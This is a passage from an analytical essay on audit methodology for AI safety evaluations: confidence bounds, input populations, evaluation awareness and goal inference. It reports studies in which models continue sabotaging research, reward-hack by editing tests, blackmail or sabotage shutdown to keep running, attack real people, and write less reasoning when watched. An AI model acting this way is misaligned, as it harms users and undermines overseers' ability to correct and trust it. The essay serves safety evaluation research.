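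But the grouped figures can be misleading. Suppose B's tasks start out like A's and become pressured because B's first attempt at the code usually fails. B is then causing the pressure, so a company that switches from A to B should expect a rate near 27.1 percent. Comparing the models within groups would hide this. Auditors can avoid the problem by grouping tasks by what was fixed before the model started, such as the wording of the request or the state of the repository.

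Pooling can also hide harm when the mix of inputs stays the same. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The results pooled over all contexts showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts bias worsened significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but if the models answered the same questions before and after training, ordinary averaging is enough to explain it, because better or unchanged results in other groups can mask a worse result in one.

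### What zero failures show

Many audits report that a model never misbehaved. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record at least one time in twenty is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after 300 clean runs, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent.

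Kaur applies this to public test suites such as AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, we can be 95 percent confident that it complies with fewer than 0.57 percent of requests of this kind. The test is useful for detecting common failures but often misses rare ones. A model that complies with 0.1 percent of such requests would still have a 59 percent chance of refusing all 520. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts.

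Kaur also considers how much a result should shift someone's belief between a given failure rate and half that rate. Between 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean record on 520 prompts favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure still favors it by about 7 to 1, because a 1 percent rate would produce about five failures on average. Between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, a clean record favors the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favors the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. Clean benchmark results are therefore useful evidence about frequent harms, but critics who call them worthless are nearly right when the harms are rare.

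The 3/*n* bound assumes independent runs, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides *n* by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as roughly 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from about 0.6 to about 2 percent. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly when it is large.

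Published figures don't always make clear what *n* counts. In an example Kaur takes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were bad. Readers can calculate a rate of about 1.2 percent per prompt, but not the rate per response, which users would want to know.

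More runs tighten the bound on the rate of misbehavior for the tested population, but the bound still doesn't apply to any other population. A self-driving car that its makers hardly tested in snow can have a clean record and still fail a customer who drives in snow every day. Kaur concludes that a clean record places no limit on the rate in deployment unless the auditor adds an assumption that links the tested population to the one in deployment.

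One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than *k* times as common in deployment as in the test, so the deployment rate is at most *k* times the tested rate. Suppose a test finds no misbehavior in 520 runs, 500 on ordinary tasks and 20 on pressured ones. The upper bound on the tested rate is 0.57 percent. If a fifth of deployment tasks are pressured, they are 5.2 times as common there as in the test, and the upper bound on the deployment rate is 3.0 percent. For pressured tasks alone, the upper bound from the 20 runs is 13.9 percent.

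The assumption must also hold within the groups, and auditors seldom have the data to check it. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is expected, since the benchmark prompts were designed to imitate attackers, and Kaur points out that they may be close to real attacks, for which no large public collection exists. But finding no misbehavior on these prompts doesn't establish how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

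Some recent papers state these limits in their claims. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation procedure on 20 components and found no false alarms. It reports an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false-alarm rate and excludes component types that were not in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives certificates that bound the chance of an agent completing a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It states that the certificates depend on "transport assumptions that audits do not test" (assumptions about how results carry over to new conditions) and that changing these assumptions can change a certificate substantially.

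### Sabotage from a clean start and from a bad one

In April 2026 UK AISI published results from two sets of inputs that led to different conclusions about the same models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models acting as research agents inside an AI company. The institute wrote 297 scenarios, which varied the purpose and method of the research and whether it threatened the continued operation of the model being tested. No model sabotaged the work in any scenario. The automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers found that these were false positives.

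For the other set, a separate model wrote realistic records of an agent that had begun to sabotage its research. The institute cut these records off at various points and gave them to each of the four models as if they were that model's own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none.

The models are tied on the ordinary scenarios but clearly differ on the continuations. UK AISI considers the ordinary scenarios more direct evidence about whether a model would sabotage research spontaneously, since a deployed model might never encounter a history like those in the continuation test. But when several models share a project, one could inherit work that another has started to sabotage. If that happened on a share *w* of tasks, Mythos Preview would continue the sabotage on about 0.07*w* of all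 tasks, or 7 in 100,000 if *w* were 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured *w*. It is probably tiny if models rarely start sabotage, as the results on the ordinary scenarios suggest, but it could be larger if an attacker planted such histories.

Applying the 3/*n* rule to 297 clean scenarios gives an upper bound of about 1 percent. That bound would apply to the real rate only if the scenarios were a random sample of the company's research tasks, but the institute wrote them for the test. The institute also cautions that the scenarios cover a limited range of situations and that all four models could tell them from real use when asked.

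Some runs also give a model little opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the institute also found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the four models often refused to take part in the research. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so counting refusals as clean runs makes the bound look tighter than it is. If a model refused half of 300 tasks, the bound for the tasks it worked on would be 2 percent instead of 1 percent. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused in the later round, although Kirk, Souly and colleagues add in the full report of the same title that all the models sometimes completed only part of a task.

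The same tests included cases in which the inherited history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. In those cases, Mythos Preview's visible output disagreed with its private reasoning 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader who took the 65 percent as a share of all runs would overstate how often this happened by a factor of at least 14.

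### Rates from real traffic

The most direct way to get the weights right is to sample inputs from actual use. For a model that hasn't been released, these inputs can come from conversations with its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off each conversation with an earlier model after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 categories of misbehavior in the simulated replies, and the resulting rate served as the forecast for the new model.

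The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared its simulation with a set of difficult prompts, taken from real use and selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for the difficult prompts. Selecting prompts for past failures gives old weaknesses far more weight than they have in ordinary traffic.

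Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. For an auditor who already has the previous model's rates, the simulation is therefore most useful when the new model behaves differently, though that is hard to know beforehand.

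The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which were the right population, but the largest errors remained. If they had perfectly reproduced the conditions in which the model runs, the largest error from using the older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

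The input population may still have mattered, because a simulated search that returns different results from the real one changes the input even when every user message is identical. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the production software. They have since fixed that difference, but they expect tools to remain difficult to simulate. For about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by OpenAI employees, they had a language model simulate the tools. When this model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, a second model asked to identify the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

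Someone still has to define the population when an audit uses real traffic. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. It also drew user messages with equal probability, so a person who sent 200 messages counted 200 times as much as a person who sent one. This weighting suits an estimate of how many replies will go wrong, but estimating how many people will receive a bad reply requires different weights. Traffic also changes over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may account for some of this.

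Outside auditors usually can't get a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. They give an auditor with no other access a rough but usable estimate of how a chatbot behaves, though nobody has shown that the method would work for agents.

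### Failures too rare to sample

A sample of ordinary traffic contains few or no rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose all of these catastrophes occur in a group that makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations, and 1 percent of the group's conversations fail. A million random conversations would contain about ten from the group and, on average, 0.1 failures. If the auditor instead runs 1,000 conversations from the group, about ten will fail, and multiplying the 1 percent failure rate by the group's share gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. But the auditor has to know which group to test and how large it is. If the estimated share is off by a factor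 of five, the estimated overall rate will be too, and the audit will miss any failures outside the group.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a way to forecast failures that never occurred in the test. Their method relies on the fact that a model can have a small chance of misbehaving on an input even if it has never misbehaved on that input before. They call this chance, the behavior's *f*(*x*), the elicitation probability. They estimate it for each input in a small test set, either by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output. They then examine how the largest values grow as the number of inputs increases.

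$Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only 1 in *n* inputs exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*, $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$, so $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ falls from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. Two more tenfold increases in *n* bring it to about 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for $Q(100{,}000)$ is roughly 1.7 percent. An auditor could therefore see no failures in a test of 1,000 inputs and still forecast that 100,000 inputs would probably include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

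These forecasts cover three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among the *n* inputs, the share of inputs whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each input runs once. The last can be high even when the others are low. If each of 500,000 inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 99.3 percent chance that at least one will do so.

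In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and underestimated it 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the inputs instead of only the ten highest, underestimated it 72 percent of the time. A tenfold error is large, but the 3/*n* bound does not estimate the highest probability at all.

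The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same population. That held in these experiments, because one language model wrote all the requests for a given substance from one set of instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Even a perfect forecast would cover only the worst of *n* inputs drawn from that population, which may be much milder than the worst input someone could construct. Searching deliberately for that input, however, can turn up failures too rare to ever occur in use.

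Auditors may also want to know what a rare failure usually looks like, which one strange example can't tell them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing such failures in the proportions in which the model itself would produce them. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes transcript *y*, and *S* is the set of transcripts that show the behavior, the target is

$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } S,$$

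and zero for every other transcript. To know the right answer, the researchers sampled 50 million responses from a small model to each of 20 WildChat prompts, a billion in all, and labeled them for seven behaviors such as profanity or the use of a Chinese character. Some of the methods they compare raise the frequency of a behavior by training the model on its own failures, others by writing a new system prompt. Either change can make failures common enough to study, but the altered model may swear in situations, or in words, that the original would almost never have chosen. Comparing its output with the 50 million responses shows how far this has happened.

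## How test scenarios differ from the inputs they stand for

In many recent audits, a language model writes the inputs. Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, uses three models. An auditor model receives a short instruction that names a behavior and a setting, and invents a scenario. It writes the system prompt, the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the result of each tool call the audited model makes. The audited model responds turn by turn. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores how clearly the behavior appeared, by default from 1 to 10. Developers publish findings from such audits in their system cards, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes.

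The tested population is whatever this process generates, so it depends on the auditor model, its instruction, any documents it can consult and the number of turns it gets. It also depends on the audited model, because the auditor writes each message in response to that model's last reply. Swapping one auditor model for another changes *D* but not *f*.

### Giving the auditor something to read

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much the scores change when the auditor model has extra material. They used Petri to audit coding agents for three behaviors:

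- harmful compliance, which means carrying out a harmful instruction mixed in with ordinary work;
- reward hacking, which means getting an impossible task to pass by a workaround;
- sycophancy, which here means endorsing a faulty code change when the user pushes for it.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited both Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, making four pairs. Each auditor had 60 turns to plan and run its audit.

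In the first condition the auditor had only its instruction. In the second it could also browse a real codebase, a fairly obscure open-source program that checks database scripts for security problems. In the third it could read transcripts of the audited model working on a published benchmark for a similar behavior, along with the benchmark's abstract. For reward hacking, the benchmark was a version of ImpossibleBench, with its contradictory tests. Slater and colleagues planned 20 runs for each combination of behavior, pair and condition, and averaged the scores of three judge models. These are the average scores for reward hacking:

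| Auditor and audited model | Instruction only | With codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok, DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok, Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across the four pairs, the odds ratio was 0.28 for the codebase (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.52) and 24.7 for the transcripts (12.4 to 49.2). Each ratio is for the odds that a run scores above a given point on the scale, and the statistical model assumes that the ratio is the same at every point. If half of the runs scored above 3 with only the instruction, the codebase would lower that share to 22 percent and the transcripts would raise it to 96 percent. An odds ratio of 24.7 therefore doesn't mean that the agents cheated 25 times as often.

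The transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs. The codebase's effect comes from the two pairs with Grok as the auditor. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the scores were already near the minimum of 1, so they could hardly fall further.

Slater and colleagues tested whether the transcripts helped by revealing how a particular model tends to cheat. They gave the auditors the ImpossibleBench abstract without any transcripts, again with 20 runs per pair, and this produced most of the increase seen with the transcripts. The transcripts seemed to add a little more, mainly when Grok was the audited model. The abstract explains how the benchmark provokes cheating, so it probably showed the auditors how to do the same.

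Another follow-up used the instructions from an earlier study, which described reward hacking in different words. With these instructions, the transcripts had no visible effect. A library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but neither the transcripts nor the library had a statistically significant effect under the earlier study's yes-or-no grading.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviors (*p* = 0.055 for harmful compliance and 0.095 for sycophancy). Scores for some individual pairs did change a good deal. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. They sensibly treat such results as descriptive, since with this many comparisons some large differences would occur by chance.

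The analysis of harmful compliance covers only the pairs with Grok as the auditor. GPT-5.6's safeguards flagged these audits as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked it from writing them, except when it had the codebase. Blocks and refusals by the auditor model therefore also shape the tested population, because they keep scenarios out of the audit.

The three judges agreed moderately well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the three behaviors. Two of the judges ranked the runs in nearly the same order, and the third differed more from both. Their disagreement adds noise, but the same panel scored every condition, so that noise probably doesn't explain the jump from 1.7 to 6.1. Slater and colleagues collected no human scores, so they couldn't have detected a bias that all three judges shared.

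Grok 4.5's average score for reward hacking is 1.3 or 9.1 depending on what the auditor had read. Each score correctly describes its own batch of scenarios, so the table shouldn't be read as a finding about Grok 4.5 in general. The auditor with the transcripts found the behavior more reliably, which makes it the better choice for learning whether Grok 4.5 ever cheats. Neither score shows how often it cheats for customers, because nobody has compared the scenarios with customers' tasks. The order of the two audited models is also uncertain. With Grok as the auditor, Grok scored higher than DeepSeek when the auditor had only its instruction and lower when the auditor had the codebase, although the intervals overlap in both cases.

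Slater and colleagues don't know why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have limited the auditor to a setting with few temptations, so that the low scores reflect a less inventive auditor. Or agents may take shortcuts less readily in a realistic project than in a toy one, which would make the low scores closer to what happens in deployment. The judges' realism ratings rose clearly in only two pairs, the same two in which reward hacking fell, but we would expect that under either explanation.

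### Asking a model what it would do

In a Petri audit, the model has to act, even if only on simulated files. In many safety tests, by contrast, the model only reads a description of a situation and gives an answer. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's questionnaire answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its commands and stores its notes. Inferring the agent's behavior from the model's answers assumes that behavior stays the same even though answering a questionnaire differs from acting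 as an agent in what the model receives, what it can do, how long the interaction lasts and how it processes the information.

The main example is an AI system inside a company that is about to replace it. The questionnaire version describes this situation in a few sentences, points out that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. The agent version mixes lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office chat about a rival's product and a cheerful email that mentions the new version. The agent has to work out for itself that the email concerns its own replacement. The questionnaire ends after one answer, but the agent can respond in many small steps, each of which may look harmless, and adjust its plan as it sees the results. The scaffold may also prompt it to plan and give it a memory.

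The same gap exists for the coding agent. It changed a correct test to make faulty code pass in the working-days task, where nobody had asked whether it would do so. If an auditor asked, it would presumably say no.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's best evidence comes from comparisons of chat models with agents. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite Anthropic's 2025 experiments, in which agents from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96 percent of cases. That result can't establish a gap between answers and conduct unless someone also asks the same models what they would do in that situation. Their evidence that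 scaffolds make models better at puzzles and programming is weaker still, because their argument is about propensity, not ability.

The best reply is that a questionnaire can be useful without resembling deployment, as long as it predicts how the model behaves there. A personality questionnaire is useful if people who score as extraverts behave like extraverts at parties, even though filling it in is nothing like going to a party. On this view, the differences between a chat and an agent's work are a reason to check whether the answers predict the agent's behavior, but they can't show that the answers don't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept much of this. They call the question open and their evidence preliminary, and they allow that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. They also propose giving the questionnaire to models that researchers have trained to have a known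 dangerous tendency, to see whether it detects that tendency.

The reply seems right about what would settle the question, but the results so far are discouraging for questionnaires. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models are poor at predicting their own behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which studied the UK AISI hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people outside the test. In simulated replicas of the exercise, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so an auditor who had only asked the question would have got a reassuring answer.

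### When the model suspects a test

An agent can also behave differently in a test scenario because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is in a test. (Some definitions, including UK AISI's, also require that the model changes its behavior as a result.) The tested population then contains inputs that the model recognizes or suspects are tests and inputs that it doesn't, and the auditor can't tell which are which by looking at them.

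Suppose a model suspects a test in 60 percent of an audit's runs. It misbehaves in 2 percent of those runs and in 12 percent of the rest. The audit finds

$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 12\% = 6\%.$$

If the model suspects a test in only 5 percent of deployment runs, and the rates within the two groups stay the same, the rate in deployment is

$$0.05 \times 2\% + 0.95 \times 12\% = 11.5\%.$$

The audit's figure is then about half the true one, although every run in it was correctly scored.

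There is good evidence that audits look different from deployment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites earlier work in which models compared transcripts of Petri audits with matching deployment transcripts and rated the audit as less realistic 95 percent of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. At the best layer of every model, the classifier scored a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70 percent of the time. A classifier could do this by detecting differences in topic or style, however, so the result doesn't by itself establish that the models represent being in a test.

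The calculation above has the same problem, because it assumes that the two groups of runs differ only in the model's suspicion, and they almost certainly differ in content too. A scenario may arouse suspicion because its temptation is crude, and a model might refuse a crude temptation whether or not it thought anyone was watching. The 2 percent would then be the rate for crude temptations and the 12 percent the rate for subtle ones, and suspicion would make no difference.

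The 12 percent also wouldn't carry over to deployment. An auditor model writes scenarios to provoke misbehavior, while most real tasks offer no opportunity for it. If only 1 in 20 of the unsuspecting runs in deployment offered one, and the model behaved well in the other 19, the overall misbehavior rate would be 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 12, or about 0.7 percent, far below the audit's 6 percent. Without knowing how the content differs, the auditor can't tell whether the audit's figure is too low or too high.

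### Changing nothing but the cue

An auditor can separate the effect of a model suspecting a test from the effect of the scenario's content by running the same scenario with and without a sign that it is a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) did this with 20 models from 13 developers. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as low or high, giving 32 scenarios. Every model rated each scenario ten times as written and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

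The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell by between 5.4 and 26.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell the most, from 26.8 to almost zero.

Adding the sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the weight on success and domestic support had clearly fallen, while the weight on civilian victims had barely changed, so there is little evidence that the models became more concerned about civilians. An auditor who ran only the version with the sentence would have misjudged the main consideration for nine of the models.

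Because the scenarios were identical, differences in content can't explain these results. But the results don't show how suspicion affects a model in an ordinary audit. The sentence tells the model both that it is being tested and what the test is about, so the model may treat it as an instruction to apply human values. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about questionnaires also apply here, because the models only gave a number in response to a description, and an agent that notices a suspicious file name could behave quite differently.

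Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. In the replicas of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, where the people were real. If a model misbehaves more when it suspects a test, an audit can overstate how often it misbehaves in deployment. For example, suppose it misbehaves 12 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 2 percent otherwise. If it suspects a test in 60 percent of audit scenarios and 5 percent of deployment inputs, the misbehavior rate would be 8 percent in the audit and 2.5 percent in deployment.

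Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment. The model's reasons for thinking that the people were simulated were invalid, so it may reach the same conclusion in deployment. The model's stated suspicion may also be partly an excuse for something it was going to do anyway, in which case sorting the runs by stated suspicion would reverse cause and effect.

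### How often models suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described the institute's tests of models before release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

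A share this high leaves few runs for comparison. In an audit of 300 runs, only 12 would lack any such thought, and if all 12 were clean, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate in that group was below 22 percent. Considering a possibility is also much weaker than believing it. If such thoughts appear in nearly every test, they may also appear in much of the model's real work, and the test and deployment would then differ less than the 96 percent suggests. To apply the calculation, the auditor needs the corresponding share for deployment, which can't be measured in a test.

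Anthropic reports a different measure for the same model, the share of automated audit transcripts that scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness. That share was 43 percent, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), quotes the 43 percent from the system card. A score of 6 requires signs inside the model that connect its awareness to a concrete choice, so the 43 percent estimates how often awareness affected what the model did. The model may have suspected a test far more often.

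As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know whether to adjust the audit's result up or down. At least one outside evaluator has responded to this uncertainty by declining to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts that the evaluator judged the evaluations of a frontier model unreliable because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

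Counting what models write can also miss suspicion they don't express. 凤凰网科技 mentions an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know a monitor is watching. If a newer model voices less suspicion than an older one, it might therefore only be writing down less of its reasoning.

### More realistic scenarios

One remedy is to make the scenarios harder to recognize as tests. UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri to simulate realistic deployment environments. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* has the auditor criticize and revise each message before sending it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the audited model, this raised the share of comparisons in which the audit seemed more realistic than deployment from 10 to 26 percent, and the model voiced less suspicion. The share would be about 50 percent if the two were indistinguishable,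 so a wide gap remains.

Making a scenario more realistic doesn't guarantee a more accurate rate, because the revision can change the temptation to misbehave as well as the signs of a test. In the example with rates of 2 and 12 percent, reducing suspicion from 60 to 20 percent of runs should raise the audit's figure from 6 to 10 percent. But in the experiment by Slater and colleagues, reward hacking fell in the two pairs where the codebase made the scenarios more realistic. The judges saw few signs of evaluation awareness in most runs, with or without the codebase, so a change in suspicion probably doesn't explain the drop.

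Chupilkin recommends that auditors compare versions of a test that make its purpose more and less obvious, and report both results. For the coding agent, an auditor could run the working-days task as it stands and again with a file called "eval_config" in the folder, changing nothing else. If the agent edits the test equally often in both versions, the cue probably has little effect on its behavior in that task. If the rates differ, the auditor knows the direction and size of the effect for one task and one cue, but would still need to find out how often developers' folders contain anything similar.

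## When different inputs suggest different goals

Even when nothing about the working-days task suggests a test, the coding agent's edit to the test file fits more than one goal, and rerunning the task can't show which goal the agent has. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's goal from its behavior, have long known about this problem. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. Amin and Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behavior in one fixed environment. One of them gives every action the same score, which makes any behavior optimal. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, because several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts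 and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

An auditor who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do on new inputs, because that also depends on what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that always picks the treatment with the better average result. Both the AI and the observer know exactly how two treatments have worked so far. Among the 40 percent of patients with a certain level of blood pressure, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug brings every patient to that level.

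The old data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Treatment 1 could succeed in 40 to 100 percent of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20 to 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so an AI with either preference could have produced the same record. Bellot and colleagues derive exact conditions for ruling out a choice. With these success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had the relevant blood pressure, because treatment 1 would then be better whatever the AI believed about the rest.

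### Two reasons to resist a shutdown

An auditor can learn more about an agent's goal from inputs on which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. In a hypothetical example, a model sometimes resists shutdown by disabling the program that would carry it out. One hypothesis is that the model is trying to keep itself running (self-preservation), and the other is that it is only trying to finish its task. When the shutdown interrupts a task, both hypotheses predict resistance with probability 0.6. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so resistance on these inputs does not favor either hypothesis, however many cases the auditor observes.

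When the shutdown comes after the task is done, the model still resists with probability 0.6 under the self-preservation hypothesis, but with probability 0.05 under the task hypothesis. One case of resistance now favors self-preservation by 0.6/0.05, or 12 to 1. One case of compliance favors the task hypothesis by 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4 to 1. An auditor who thought the task hypothesis was ten times as likely would, after a single case of resistance, consider self-preservation slightly more likely, at 12 to 10.

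The mix of inputs can hide this evidence. If the shutdown interrupts the task in 270 of 300 runs, the overall rate of resistance should be 60 percent under self-preservation and 54.5 percent under the task hypothesis. The difference is clearer in the other 30 runs, where we should see about 18 cases of resistance under self-preservation and one or two under the task hypothesis.

If two cases of resistance after a finished task were independent, together they would favor self-preservation by 144 to 1, but two runs of the same scenario may not be independent. The probabilities are also more precise than any real hypothesis would justify. "Self-preservation" could mean a strong drive or a slight preference, and a slight preference predicts hardly any resistance when the instructions are clear.

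### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were working through a series of math problems when a message told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown program, sometimes even when instructed to allow a shutdown.

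Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment, mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they describe in *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem at once. With 1,000 runs of each version, they found:

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
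| Clearer instruction that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The model complied in 7 percent of runs, but it didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all the others, since trying to submit its answers early also counted as noncompliance. The last row is the real counterpart of the finished task in the invented example. If self-preservation led to resistance 60 percent of the time, a thousand compliant runs in a row would be practically impossible. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of resistance in this setting is below about 0.3 percent. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 of their runs.

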